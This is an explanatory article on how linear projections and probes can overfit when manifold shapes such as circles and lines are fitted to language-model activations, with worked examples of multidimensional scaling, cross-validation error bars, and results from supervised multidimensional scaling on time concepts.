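# Overfitting in manifold analysis of neural activations, and what cross-validation error bars can rule out

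## Neural activations and the shapes fitted to them

Manifold analysis of neural activations is a branch of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a trained neural network computes by examining its internals. Researchers record the network's activations, the numbers inside it as it processes text about a concept such as dates or places, and look for a simple shape in them, such as a circle, a line, a sphere, or a set of clusters. The activations come in lists thousands of entries long, so every published picture depends on a method that reduces them to two or three dimensions. These methods can overfit, producing a shape that matches the samples they were fitted to but fails on new ones.

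### From a prompt to a matrix

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each token has a list of numbers, and each layer adds to the values in that list. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), a review of the field, calls this running total by its usual name, the residual stream. An activation is the list at one layer and one token position for one input. For example, a researcher might feed in "It's noon on Monday" and record the numbers at "Monday" after layer 19.

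The model's designers choose the length of the list, written d. It is 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, and 3,584 in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. The list is long because it has to hold any information about the token and its context that later layers may use. Even so, many researchers think it is too short to give each feature its own coordinate. According to the superposition hypothesis, as stated in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a model encodes far more features than it has dimensions by letting features share them. This means no single coordinate holds the weekday, so someone looking for it has to search a great many combinations of coordinates.

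A single activation is only one point, so researchers collect many to look for a shape. Gurnee and Tegmark (*Language Models Represent Space and Time*, 2023) ran tens of thousands of names of places, people and artworks through a model, one at a time, and saved the activation at the last token of each name. Stacking n such activations as rows gives an n × d matrix. Each row has a label, the concept value, such as the latitude and longitude of a place or the year a historical figure died. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (*Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, 2025) did the same with calendar dates, using sentences about people who did something on a given date, such as the 16th of January. They rescaled the dates so that 1 January became 0 and 31 December became 1.

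These matrices often have many more columns (coordinates) than rows (activations). *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) used 99 sentences about ages, 150 about temperatures, 199 about years and 420 about days of the week, each represented by 4,096 coordinates. Tiblias and colleagues capped their searches at 500 activations. Gurnee and Tegmark's dataset of 39,585 place names is among the larger ones.

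### Circles, lines and maps

A feature manifold is a low-dimensional shape on which activations lie as the value of a concept varies. It is an open question whether activations meet the strict mathematical definition of a manifold, and Bhalla and colleagues call the word "partly convention" and "partly hope".

The best-known examples are the circles that Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found for weekdays and months in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They gave two open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, small calendar sums such as "Two days from Monday is". There were 49 weekday prompts (seven days by seven durations) and 144 month prompts (twelve months by twelve durations). They then plotted the activations at the starting day or month along the two directions in which those activations varied most. At many layers the points formed a ring. When they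 moved an activation to another day's place on the ring, the model's answer tended to change to match. The weekday points cluster at the corners of a heptagon, and Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, dispute that the stretches between the clusters mean anything.

Activations for other concepts form other shapes. *Number Representations in LLMs* (AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues, 2025) reported that activations for numbers fall in order along a line, with large numbers spaced more closely. Gurnee and Tegmark recovered a recognisable map of the world from activations for place names.

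### How the methods work

All of these pictures use a linear projection, in which each coordinate of the picture is a weighted sum of the original coordinates, with the same weights for every sample. This can be written as z = Wx, where x is an activation with d entries, z is its position in the picture with m entries, and W is an m × d matrix of weights. Activations from Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 entries, so a two-dimensional picture of them has 2 × 4,096 = 8,192 weights. A shadow is a projection from three dimensions to two, and its shape depends on the angle of the light. A coil spring casts a ring when lit from the end and a zigzag when lit from the side. The methods differ in how they choose W.

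Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the average activation from every sample, which centres the points on zero, and finds the direction along which they vary most. It then finds the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. The first two or three of these directions, called components, serve as the axes of the plot. If the concept of interest accounts for little of the variation, PCA can miss it or place it in a later component. Engels and colleagues also found rings in GPT-2, a small older model, where the ring usually showed best in components two and three because the first component tracked something like overall intensity. They plotted the components that showed the circle most clearly.

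Classical multidimensional scaling (MDS) computes the positions of objects from the distances between them. *Generating semantic maps through multidimensional scaling* (van der Klis and Tellings, 2020) compares this to redrawing a map from a table of driving distances between cities. The steps are short enough to follow by hand for three objects, where A and B are one unit apart, B and C are one unit apart, and A and C are two units apart.

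1. Square the distances to get a table D with rows (0, 1, 4), (1, 0, 1) and (4, 1, 0).
2. Double-centre the table: subtract each row's mean and each column's mean, add back the overall mean, and multiply by −½. The result, B, has rows (1, 0, −1), (0, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 1).
3. Find the eigenvectors of B, the directions that B stretches without turning, and their eigenvalues, the amounts of stretch. Here only one eigenvalue differs from zero. It is 2, and its eigenvector is (1, 0, −1)/√2.
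4. Multiply each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue, and keep as many as the picture needs. The coordinates come out as 1, 0 and −1: three points in a row, one unit apart.

Given a table of straight-line distances between activations, classical MDS produces the same picture as PCA. But the table can hold any distances, and supervised multidimensional scaling (SMDS), the method of Tiblias and colleagues, uses distances computed from the labels.

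A linear probe is a regression in which the researcher assigns each sample a target and finds the weights that bring the projected activations as close as possible to their targets. Gurnee and Tegmark used latitudes and longitudes as targets and computed the weights with the standard ridge regression formula, Ŵ = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY, where A is the matrix of activations, Y is the matrix of targets, and λ sets a penalty on large weights. The targets can also be points on an abstract shape. Engels and colleagues trained what they call a circular probe, in which day number α has the target (cos 2πα/7, sin 2πα/7), a point on a circle. They first reduced the activations to their top five principal components "to avoid overfitting", which left 10 weights to fit instead of thousands.

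PCA is unsupervised, meaning that it uses only the activations. Probes are supervised because they also use the concept values. Partial least squares (PLS) is supervised too, and looks for the directions that vary most closely with those values. This difference affected the spacing AlQuabeh and colleagues found when they applied PCA and PLS to activations for numbers grouped around powers of ten. They measured the ratio of each gap between neighbouring groups to the gap before it, which would be 10 on an evenly spaced number line and 1 on a logarithmic one. For Llama-2-7B, at the layer that suited each method best, the ratio was 0.83 with PCA and 2.62 with PLS. Large numbers were therefore closer together than on a logarithmic scale with PCA, and much less compressed with PLS.

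A more worrying result came from their control experiment, which repeated the analysis on strings of random letters, with "values" computed by treating the letters as digits in an arbitrary order. Under PCA, position along the line had a rank correlation (where 1 means perfect order) of 0.97 with the value of the numbers and only 0.45 with the value of the letter strings. Under PLS, which is supervised, the figures were 0.93 and 0.88, so it ordered the meaningless strings nearly as well as the numbers. Part of that 0.88 may reflect real structure in the activations, because longer strings have larger values and a model can represent length.

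### Overfitting and held-out data

Overfitting happens when a fit captures accidents of its particular samples as well as, or instead of, a pattern that would recur in others. The risk increases with more adjustable weights and decreases with more samples. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes have between 4,096 and 8,192 weights per predicted quantity, which they say is enough for "substantial memorization". In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to read the year from word embeddings (vectors that stand for single words), giving the probes more and more principal components, and therefore more weights. The extra components helped at first. When there were as many components as training samples, the error on those samples nearly vanished, and the error on other samples rose sharply to a peak.

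The remedy is to choose the weights using some of the samples, called the training data, and judge the fit on the rest, called the held-out or test data. Every point on Gurnee and Tegmark's published world map is held out, so the map is much stronger evidence than the same picture drawn from training points would be.

Setting data aside for testing leaves less for fitting, which is a problem when there are only a few hundred samples, and a single split may give a low error by chance. In k-fold cross-validation, the researcher divides the samples into k equal parts, or folds, fits the method on all but one of them, measures the error on the one left out, and repeats this until every fold has been the test set once. Suppose there are 50 activations in five folds of ten. Each fit uses 40 activations, and the error is the average squared distance between the ten held-out points and their correct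 positions on a circle. The five errors might be 0.30, 0.34, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.32.

The scores from the five folds average 0.32. Their standard deviation, which describes how far single folds differ from the average, is about 0.045. The standard error describes how much the average would be likely to vary if the researcher collected new data and repeated the whole analysis. Researchers usually estimate it by dividing the standard deviation by the square root of the number of folds, which here gives 0.045/√5, or about 0.02. A paper would print 0.32 ± 0.02, or draw a bar reaching 0.02 above and below the point. Tiblias and colleagues report their scores in this form, from ten folds repeated five times.

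Dividing by √5 treats the five errors as independent measurements, but they are not quite independent, since any two of the five fits share 30 of their 40 training samples. A small standard error indicates that 0.32 is stable, but it doesn't show that the fit is good, because a method applied to pure noise can also produce a stable number.

### Where a circle can come from

When a plot shows a circle, then, is the circle in the activations, in the method, or in the samples somebody chose?

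There is good reason to think the weekday ring is in the activations, because PCA finds it without access to the labels, so the labels cannot have put the days in order. This is harder to establish with a supervised method, as an example from Gurnee and Tegmark shows. A model might store only which country each place is in, as a set of unrelated yes-or-no features. A probe could give each country's feature a weight equal to that country's latitude and longitude, producing a plausible world map with every city at the centre of its country. The geometry would come from the probe's targets, since the model would contain no information about where countries lie. The map would even pass an ordinary held-out test if the training data included other places in the same countries.

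The choice of samples can also produce a shape. Tiblias and colleagues found that durations from one day to four years lie on a line with logarithmic spacing. They note that the durations in their prompts were also logarithmically spaced, and they leave open whether the compression comes from the models or the dataset.

Whether a fitted shape is real matters for steering, which means changing a model's activations while it runs in order to change what it does. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) fitted a smooth curve through the average activation for each weekday and pushed activations along it. The model's answers moved through the days in order, whereas pushing in a straight line made them jump between days that are not neighbours. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell,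 2026) used a supervised method to find a curve for time, and moving along it changed the release years a model gave for famous songs, films and books. A curve fitted to noise would offer no such control. Even a real curve may be the wrong thing to push on. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen2.5-7B represents numbers on a curved shape but largely relies on a single straight direction when it compares two of them.

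Monitoring also depends on a fit that generalizes. A monitor can use a fitted projection to compute a quantity from a model's activations and warn people when the model is in a state they want to know about. If the projection has overfitted, the monitor's readings on inputs outside its training data will look normal but carry no information.

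## How a linear projection can produce any shape from noise

A linear projection computes a sample's position on each axis as a weighted sum of its d activation coordinates, with separate weights for each axis. Choosing a sample's position on an axis therefore gives one linear equation in that axis's d weights. With thousands of weights and a few hundred samples, there are more unknowns than equations, so a fitting method can put every training sample exactly where the researcher wants, even if the activations are pure noise.

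### Counting equations

A researcher wants a linear projection to place three centred samples, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), at 5, −2 and −3 on the horizontal axis. Placing (1, 0) at 5 requires a first weight of 5, and placing (0, 1) at −2 requires a second weight of −2. The third sample then lands at −5 + 2 = −3, as required, because the samples and the targets both sum to zero. Any other targets that sum to zero would also work. The vertical axis has two separate weights, so a linear map can send these three samples to the corners of a triangle of any shape.

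In general, n centred samples give n − 1 independent equations in d weights for each axis. If d is at least n − 1 and the samples are in general position, the weights can fit any set of targets exactly. General position means that no samples are redundant, as two identical activations would be. Measurements that vary continuously meet this condition with probability one.

Pires and Branco (2019), in *High dimensionality*, proved a stricter version that allows only orthogonal projections, whose axes are perpendicular and have unit length. For any n points in general position in at least n − 1 dimensions, and any two-dimensional arrangement of n points that do not all fall on one line, some orthogonal projection of the points reproduces the arrangement up to an affine transformation. An affine transformation is a combination of shifting, stretching and slanting, so a circle may come out as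 an ellipse. SMDS and linear probes don't constrain their weights this way, so they can undo the stretch and produce the circle itself.

The proof starts by standardising the data, which means rescaling them so that every direction has the same variance and no two directions are correlated. When d is at least n − 1, every pair of standardised points is √(2(n − 1)) apart. Three points form an equilateral triangle, and four form a regular tetrahedron. With 450 points, every pair is about 30 standard deviations apart. Every dataset with the same number of points gives the same figure, so the figure doesn't show which samples were originally close together.

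Pires and Branco chose an arrangement of dots and then computed a projection that matched it, both for 400 photographs of faces with 10,304 pixels each and for 62 tissue samples with measurements of 2,000 genes. They also examined software that looks for outliers by searching through projections. One such program, ROBPCA, flagged 10 of the 40 tumour samples as outliers. On 500 simulated datasets with the same size, means and covariances but no planted outliers, it flagged a median of 12 samples out of 40, although its settings should have produced about one.

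### A circle, a line and an elephant

The same arithmetic applies to the calendar-date experiments of Tiblias and colleagues. With a cap of 500 activations and ten folds, each fit uses 450 activations. In Llama-3.2-3B, one of the models they studied, each activation has 3,072 entries. Suppose we replace the activations with noise, drawing every entry independently from a standard normal distribution, and give each row a random date. To place each row at its date's position on a circle, a linear projection must satisfy 449 independent equations per axis, and it has 3,072 weights per axis. An exact solution therefore exists, with 2,623 degrees of freedom left on each axis, so the training stress is zero.

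In practice the stress is slightly above zero, because SMDS finds its weights with the same ridge formula as Gurnee and Tegmark's probes. The ridge penalty is necessary here because AᵀA, computed from the 450 centred activations, is a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix of rank 449 and so has no inverse. Tiblias and colleagues set the penalty, λ, to 0.1. In noise of this kind, the squared projections of the 450 activations onto any direction in their span sum to at least about (√3072 − √449)², or 1,170. The penalty therefore shrinks the fitted picture by less than 0.1/1,170 of its size, so distances in it are wrong by less than one part in ten thousand and the training stress stays below 10⁻⁸.

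A straight line gives the same result, and so does the outline of an elephant. A researcher can trace the outline in 450 dots, assign the activations to the dots at random, and solve for the weights. SMDS allows this too, because a researcher who already has coordinates for the target can skip the scaling step and regress on them directly. The only limit is that the target has to fit in the number of dimensions being projected to. For example, three dimensions can hold at most four equidistant clusters, so a target with twelve leaves some stress however flexible the weights are.

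A good training picture is therefore not evidence by itself. An observation supports a hypothesis to the extent that it would be less likely if the hypothesis were false. Here the training stress is near zero whether the model arranges dates in a circle or at random. It also can't distinguish between a circle, a semicircle and a line, since all three fit perfectly. Held-out samples can separate these cases, because a projection fitted to noise places new samples without regard to their labels.

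### More samples than dimensions

When n − 1 exceeds d, a linear map can no longer fit every set of targets exactly, but it still fits part of the noise. After centring, the possible sets of target values for one axis span n − 1 dimensions, and weighted sums of the activations' coordinates span only a d-dimensional subspace. On average, a fraction d/(n − 1) of a random target vector's squared length lies in that subspace, so a least-squares fit to shuffled labels explains, on average, that fraction of the targets' variance on the training samples.

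An unpenalised probe trained on all 39,585 of Gurnee and Tegmark's place names would explain roughly 10% to 21% of the variance in shuffled latitudes, depending on the model's width. That is well above zero but far too little to produce a recognisable map.

Pires and Branco show that the effect fades gradually as the number of dimensions falls. They looked for a projection of the 62 tissue samples that separated tumours from normal tissue, using only 60, 50, 40, 30, 20 and then 10 randomly chosen genes. The match got worse at each step, but they could still see the two groups with 10 genes. They take this as a warning about interpreting patterns when n/d is too small. The example is harder to interpret than their theorem, however, because tumours do differ from normal tissue in their gene activity. With shuffled labels, 10 genes would be expected to explain about 10/61, or 16%, of the variance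 by chance, and some of the separation beyond that is probably real.

### Most directions and the best direction

The argument so far concerns supervised fits, in which each sample has an assigned position. A researcher can also search for a striking shape without labels, which statisticians call projection pursuit. The usual procedure scores each direction by how far the distribution of the projected points is from Gaussian, and keeps the direction with the highest score.

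*Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1984) showed that most projections of high-dimensional data are approximately Gaussian, under conditions that hold when the points have similar lengths and are nearly at right angles to one another. Each projected value is a sum of many small contributions, and such sums tend towards a bell curve. *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2008) gives versions of the result for a fixed number of points n and dimension d. These results might seem to make it safe to search for a non-Gaussian direction and treat it as a discovery.

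A result about most projections allows exceptions, and a search can find them. Bickel, Kur and Nadler (2018), in *Projection pursuit in high dimensions*, studied unstructured data consisting of independent Gaussian noise with the same variance in every direction. They found that with many more dimensions than samples, they could approximate any distribution by choosing the right projection. Radojicic, Nordhausen and Virta (2021), in *Kurtosis-Based Projection Pursuit for Matrix-Valued Data*, reconcile Diaconis and Freedman with Pires and Branco by noting that the first result describes a limit and the second a finite sample. The difference between a typical direction and a chosen one seems more important, since Bickel and colleagues also work in the limit and still find exceptions.

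The shapes a search can find in noise depend on α, the limit of n/d as both numbers grow. The table combines the results of Bickel and colleagues with the restatement of them in *Overparametrized linear dimensionality reductions* (Montanari and Zhou, 2022), for projections of noise with variance 1 onto one axis.

| n/d | Distributions that some projection of pure noise can approximate |
|---|---|
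| approaches 0 | any distribution |
| approaches α, with 0 < α ≤ 1 | all those with mean square up to 1/α − 1, and none with mean square above (1 + 1/√α)² |
| approaches α > 1 | some non-Gaussian ones, but only within C√(log α / α) of the standard Gaussian, for some constant C |
| grows without limit | only the standard Gaussian |

The distance in the third row is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distribution curves. The 450 activations of width 3,072 have n/d of about 0.15, so the second row applies. Its bound implies that noise of this size has a projection close to any given distribution with a mean square up to about 5.8. Most of the datasets in the previous section have even lower ratios, such as about 0.01 for the 49 weekday prompts in a model of width 4,096.

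Montanari and Zhou replaced the bounds on mean square with a sharper one based on the Wasserstein distance, which is the root-mean-square distance that points have to move to turn one distribution into another. For one axis, the largest distance between any projection of the noise and a standard Gaussian is exactly 1/√α, where α = n/d. For m axes, they proved an upper bound of C√m · √(max(log α, 1)/α) and showed that some projection reaches √(m/α). The one-axis distance is about 2.6 standard deviations of the noise at n/d = 0.15 and about 0.3 at n/d = 10.

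When independent Gaussian noise is projected onto its leading principal component, the direction of greatest variance, the points still form a bell curve, only a wider one. So PCA stretches the cloud of noise without bending it into a ring. This is partly why a ring in a PCA plot is better evidence of real structure than the same ring in a supervised plot.

A bound on distance does not settle which shapes are possible, so Montanari and Zhou also proved a bound based on dimension. A linear projection of noise cannot place all the points on a smooth s-dimensional shape in an m-dimensional picture once n/d exceeds m/(m − s). The limit is 2 for a thin curve in the plane, 3 for a surface in three dimensions, and 1 for a finite set of exact points. Counting equations gives the same thresholds. Requiring a point to lie anywhere on a circle imposes one equation, while fixing its exact position imposes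 two, so the same number of weights can fit twice as many points on a circle. The theorem rules out shapes above these ratios but does not guarantee that noise can produce them below. It also applies to slightly thickened shapes, but it does not rule out a sufficiently blurred ring.

### Directions that exist and directions that algorithms find

A direction may exist that no practical search would find. *Algorithmic Threshold for High-Dimensional Projection Pursuit I* (Huang, Sellke and Sun, 2026) determines exactly which one-dimensional distributions a large class of algorithms can find by projecting Gaussian noise. The output of these algorithms changes by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the data, however large n and d become. The class includes many gradient-based methods.

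The condition is easiest to state for distributions folded at zero, where only the size of each projected value counts. Each value can be treated as the endpoint of a continuous random walk that starts at zero. If the step size σ is 1 throughout, the endpoints form a bell curve. To produce another distribution, the algorithm has to vary σ from point to point and over time, and the average of (σ − 1)² may not exceed d/n at any moment. An algorithm in the class can approximate a folded distribution if and only if some walk within this limit produces it. With 450 samples in 3,072 dimensions, the limit is 6.8, which allows large departures from a bell curve, but with ten samples per dimension it is only 0.1.

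This limit does not protect against supervised overfitting. SMDS and linear probes use the labels to set up linear equations that can be solved directly, so they do not need to search through directions by trial and error. Separating two groups is easier still, because each sample only has to fall on the correct side of a boundary. Huang and colleagues review a threshold from the 1960s which implies that noise with random two-way labels remains perfectly separable until n/d reaches 2, or about 6,100 samples at width 3,072.

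Unsupervised searches can fail just as completely. *Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit* (Grozavescu and Girolami, 2026) analyses a search for the direction with the lowest excess kurtosis, a statistic that is 0 for a bell curve and −2 for two equal groups with no spread. The data have signal in a few directions and Gaussian noise in the rest. When the number of samples, n, is even and the noise has at least n − 1 dimensions, some direction of pure noise reaches exactly −2. If the signal occupies no more than n − 2 dimensions, no direction within the signal reaches −2, so a direction with no information gets the best score. Misleading minima also appear when the noise has fewer dimensions. Testing on separate samples exposes the error but does not find the right direction.

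### Effective dimension

These theorems assume that noise spreads equally in every direction. Real activations vary far more along some directions than others, and their coordinates are correlated, so their effective dimension is lower than the number of coordinates, d. One common measure of effective dimension is the participation ratio, (Σv)²/Σv², where the v are the variances along the principal components. It equals d when all the variances are equal and 1 when a single component has all the variance. *High-Dimensional Brain in a High-Dimensional World* (2020) describes another measure, which compares how easily flat boundaries separate the data points from one another with how easily they separate points on a high-dimensional sphere.

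A low effective dimension does not by itself prevent overfitting, because the counting argument depends on the rank of the data, not on the amount of variance in each direction. Suppose one direction has variance 100 and the other 3,071 have variance 0.01 each. The participation ratio is about 1.7, but 450 samples still span 449 dimensions after centring, so an unpenalised fit can match random labels by using large weights to amplify the tiny variations. With a ridge penalty of 0.1, the training stress still remains below 10⁻⁴.

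Low variance does limit overfitting when the fit penalizes large weights. A ridge penalty multiplies the part of the target that a given component could fit by s/(s + λ), where s is the sum of squared values along that component and λ is the penalty. The penalty barely affects components with s far above λ, while those with s far below it contribute almost nothing. In the example just given, if the 3,071 weak directions have a standard deviation of 0.1, a fit with a penalty of 0.1 can still reproduce more than 99% of a typical random target. At a standard deviation of 0.01 it can reproduce about 75%, and at 0.001 about 3%. The same penalty can therefore be negligible at one layer and severe at another, depending on the scale of the activations, so a paper that reports λ without this scale gives readers little idea of how flexible the fit was.

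Running PCA first sets a firmer limit. If a researcher keeps k components, chosen without the labels, then k replaces d in the counting argument, and a linear fit to shuffled labels explains on average k/(n − 1) of the target variance on the training samples. Engels and colleagues' circular probe uses five components, so chance would explain about 10% of the variance with 49 weekday prompts and about 3.5% with 144 month prompts. With 450 activations, chance would explain about 4.5% for 20 components and about 45% for 200. In Pires and Branco's outlier tests, only two programs behaved acceptably with both 5 and 2,000 genes, and they were the only two that began with PCA.

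But PCA may discard the concept as well. Grozavescu and Girolami note that when an irrelevant direction varies more than the relevant one, PCA can recover the irrelevant one first. Other restrictions carry a similar risk. Bickel and colleagues found that projections using only a few of the original coordinates stay Gaussian in noise. But if models spread features across many coordinates, as the superposition hypothesis proposes, such projections would miss them. Nonlinear methods such as t-SNE and UMAP need separate treatment because their flexibility does not come from a fixed number of linear weights.

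Restricting the fit also makes the training plot somewhat more informative. If 20 components explain 80% of the variance in the positions of 450 dates on a circle, chance is a poor explanation, because shuffled labels would give about 4.5%. A fit to all 3,072 coordinates would explain 100% of the variance even with shuffled labels.

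## Supervised multidimensional scaling and held-out stress

Supervised multidimensional scaling (SMDS) measures how well activations fit a shape that the researcher chooses in advance. The researcher assigns each concept value an ideal position on the shape, learns a linear projection that maps training activations to those positions, and checks whether the distances between projected held-out activations match the distances between their ideal positions. Repeating this for each shape on a list ranks the shapes by fit.

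*Shape Happens* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2025) first presented supervised multidimensional scaling (SMDS) as "Automatic Feature Manifold Discovery". By the time the journal TMLR published the paper in February 2026, its title had changed to *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis*. The new title is more accurate, because SMDS can only rank the shapes on the researcher's list. Tiblias and colleagues write in the published discussion that it tests hypotheses "rather than discovering entirely new ones". Witten and Robert Tibshirani proposed a different technique with the same name in 2011, which Witten's *superMDS* software implements.

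### From labels to a score

The procedure starts with n training activations, each with a concept value y.

1. Choose a function d(yᵢ, yⱼ) that gives the ideal distance between any two concept values. Square the distances to fill an n × n table, Dᵢⱼ = d(yᵢ, yⱼ)².
2. Double-centre the table: B = −½HDH, where H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ is the matrix that subtracts the mean.
3. Write B as VΛVᵀ, where V holds its eigenvectors and Λ its eigenvalues. Keep the m largest eigenvalues and compute Y = V_m Λ_m^½. Row i of Y is the target position of sample i.
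4. Centre the activations X and the targets Y on zero, and find the projection by ridge regression: W = YᵀX(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹, with λ = 0.1.
5. Project the held-out activations x̂ with the same W, and compute the stress from their ideal distances d̂:

S = Σ (‖Wx̂ᵢ − Wx̂ⱼ‖ − d̂ᵢⱼ)² / Σ d̂ᵢⱼ², with both sums over all pairs i < j.

Steps 1 to 3 apply classical multidimensional scaling to the distances between labels. The method does not use the activations until step 4, so the target positions are the same for every model and layer, and would be the same if the activations were replaced with noise.

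Tiblias and colleagues define the ideal projection as the one that minimises Σ(‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² − d(yᵢ, yⱼ)²)², which compares squared distances. Minimising this directly takes a lot of computation, so they regress on positions instead. The stress formula compares unsquared distances, so the W from step 4 need not have the lowest possible stress, even on the training data.

The square root of S is the root-mean-square error in the distances divided by the root-mean-square ideal distance, so a stress of 0.01 means errors of about 10%. Tiblias and colleagues report the fit score, −ln S, which rises by 0.69 each time the stress halves. Shifting, rotating or mirroring the projected points doesn't change the score, but shrinking or enlarging them does. If a projection put every point in the same place, S would be 1 and the fit score 0. The score is negative when the total squared error in the distances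 is larger than it would be in that case.

### The shapes on the list

The main experiments use seven distance functions. In the table, δ = |yᵢ − yⱼ| is the absolute difference between two concept values, ℓ = |log yᵢ − log yⱼ| is the absolute difference between their logarithms, and M is the largest concept value.

| Shape | Ideal distance | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Line | δ | evenly spaced values in a row |
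| Logarithmic line | ℓ | a row in which equal ratios have equal spacing |
| Semicircle | 2 sin(πδ/2) | an arch with the lowest and highest values at its feet |
| Logarithmic semicircle | 2 sin(πℓ/2) | the same arch with logarithmic spacing |
| Circle | 2 sin(π min(δ, 1 − δ)) | a ring on which 0 and 1 meet |
| Discrete circle | min(δ, M + 1 − δ) | numbered stops on a loop, with distance counted in stops |
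| Clusters | 0 if the values are equal, otherwise 1 | separate groups, all equally far apart |

The circle and semicircle formulas give straight-line distances between points on a circle of radius 1. The discrete circle formula instead counts steps around the loop, which sometimes makes an exact fit impossible. Among the four seasons, for example, winter and summer are two steps apart and spring is one step from each, so spring must lie exactly halfway between them. Autumn must lie at the same point for the same reason, but it should be two steps from spring.

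Multidimensional scaling produces a compromise, a square with diagonals of length 2 and sides of length 1.41 instead of 1. If the seasons are equally common, a projection that reproduces this square perfectly has a stress of 0.057 and a fit score of 2.86. In Tiblias and colleagues' experiments, the discrete circle scored 2.83 to 3.05 on the season task in seven models, while every other shape scored 5.9 to 8.0. The discrete circle scored low because its distances are impossible, so its scores are not evidence about how the models arrange the seasons.

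### Three dates on a circle

Suppose the training set contains sentences about 1 January, 2 April and 2 July. With the year rescaled to run from 0 to 1, their concept values are 0, 0.25 and 0.5. Under the circular distance function, the distance between the January and April dates is 2 sin(π/4) = √2. The distance between the April and July dates is also √2, and the distance between the January and July dates is 2.

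Squaring these distances gives a table D with rows (0, 2, 4), (2, 0, 2) and (4, 2, 0). After double-centring, B has rows (10, −2, −8)/9, (−2, 4, −2)/9 and (−8, −2, 10)/9. Two of its eigenvalues differ from zero: 2, with eigenvector (1, 0, −1)/√2, and 2/3, with eigenvector (1, −2, 1)/√6. Multiplying each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue gives the target positions:

- 1 January: (1, 1/3)
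- 2 April: (0, −2/3)
- 2 July: (−1, 1/3)

All three points lie on a circle of radius 1 centred on (0, 1/3), a quarter of a turn apart.

This example of the regression uses a hypothetical model whose activations have only two entries. The three activations, measured from their average, are (3, 1), (0, −2) and (−3, 1). XᵀX and YᵀX are then diagonal, with entries 18 and 6 for XᵀX and 6 and 2 for YᵀX. So the first coordinate of the picture is 6/18.1 = 0.331 times the first entry, and the second is 2/6.1 = 0.328 times the second entry. Without the ridge penalty, both weights would be exactly one third, and the training points would map to their targets.

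Three new sentences about the same dates, January, April and July, have activations (4, 1), (1, −2) and (−2, −1). The projection sends them to (1.326, 0.328), (0.331, −0.656) and (−0.663, −0.328). January and April are 1.399 apart, close to the ideal 1.414. April and July are 1.047 apart instead of 1.414, and January and July are 2.094 apart instead of 2. The stress is (0.015² + 0.367² + 0.094²)/(2 + 2 + 4) = 0.018, which gives a fit score of 4.0. Almost all of the stress comes from the distance between April and July.

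### Eight tasks about time

Each prompt in the study describes three people doing something at different times and ends with a cue for a name. One example gives three birthdays, 16 May for Alice, 10 March for Bob and 29 June for Charles, followed by "The oldest is". The concept value is the one belonging to the correct answer, here Bob's birthday. The five basic tasks cover dates, durations, historical events, frequencies and times of day. Three variants reuse the dates or times but ask about the season, about warm or cold months, or about the part of the day.

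Tiblias and colleagues mainly tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and gemma-2-2b, which were further trained to follow requests. They also tested the base versions of all three, and two larger instruction-tuned Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They recorded activations at three positions: the last token of the time expression, the last token of the prompt, and the name the model gave as its answer. They fitted every shape at every layer, more than sixty thousand fits in all.

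They set m to 3 because the season and part-of-day tasks need at most four equidistant clusters, which form a three-dimensional tetrahedron. Varying m from 2 to 10 made little difference to any shape except clusters. They used only activations from prompts that the model had answered correctly.

Each search was meant to use exactly 500 activations, but some of the published figures don't fit this. On the historical-event task, which has 2,000 prompts, the base versions of Llama-3.2-3B and gemma-2-2b were right about 1% of the time, which would leave about 20 activations. The standard errors for those two results are 0.18 and 0.32, while no other in the table exceeds 0.11. These are also the only two models whose best shape on this task was not a semicircle, probably because they had too little data.

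### The shapes that scored best

The table gives the best shape on each task and its cross-validated fit score in the three main models. The standard errors range from 0.014 to 0.058.

| Task | Best shape | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | gemma-2-2b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | circle | 2.50 | 3.27 | 2.97 |
| Season | clusters | 7.03 | 8.50 | 7.41 |
| Warm or cold month | clusters (Qwen: logarithmic semicircle) | 6.53 | 7.55 | 7.21 |
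| Duration | logarithmic line | 3.12 | 2.81 | 3.39 |
| Historical event | semicircle | 2.19 | 1.96 | 2.04 |
| Frequency | logarithmic line | 3.73 | 3.80 | 3.93 |
| Time of day | circle (gemma: semicircle) | 1.28 | 1.14 | 1.26 |
| Part of day | clusters | 7.07 | 8.80 | 7.59 |

The circle fit dates best in seven of the eight models. In all eight, the logarithmic line fit durations and frequencies best, and clusters fit seasons and parts of the day best. Tiblias and colleagues see this agreement as a sign that language models converge on similar representations of the same knowledge.

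The date circles predict distances between unseen dates, but imprecisely. A fit score of 2.50 means typical errors of about 29% of the typical distance, and 3.27 means about 20%. The fit was much worse for times of day, with errors of more than half the typical distance in all three main models. In the plots, times form a clear circle at the time expression itself, but not at the end of the prompt. Those prompts also state the current time, and Tiblias and colleagues suggest that the two times may interfere.

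The high scores for seasons are harder to interpret. For the warm-or-cold task, Tiblias and colleagues warn that any shape can model two clusters, because two clusters can't be put in the wrong order. When they reran the fits on resampled data, six of the seven shapes had the same score, 5.703, in Llama-3.1-8B. The circle scored exactly 0, apparently because it puts the labels 0 and 1 at the same point, which leaves no distances to fit.

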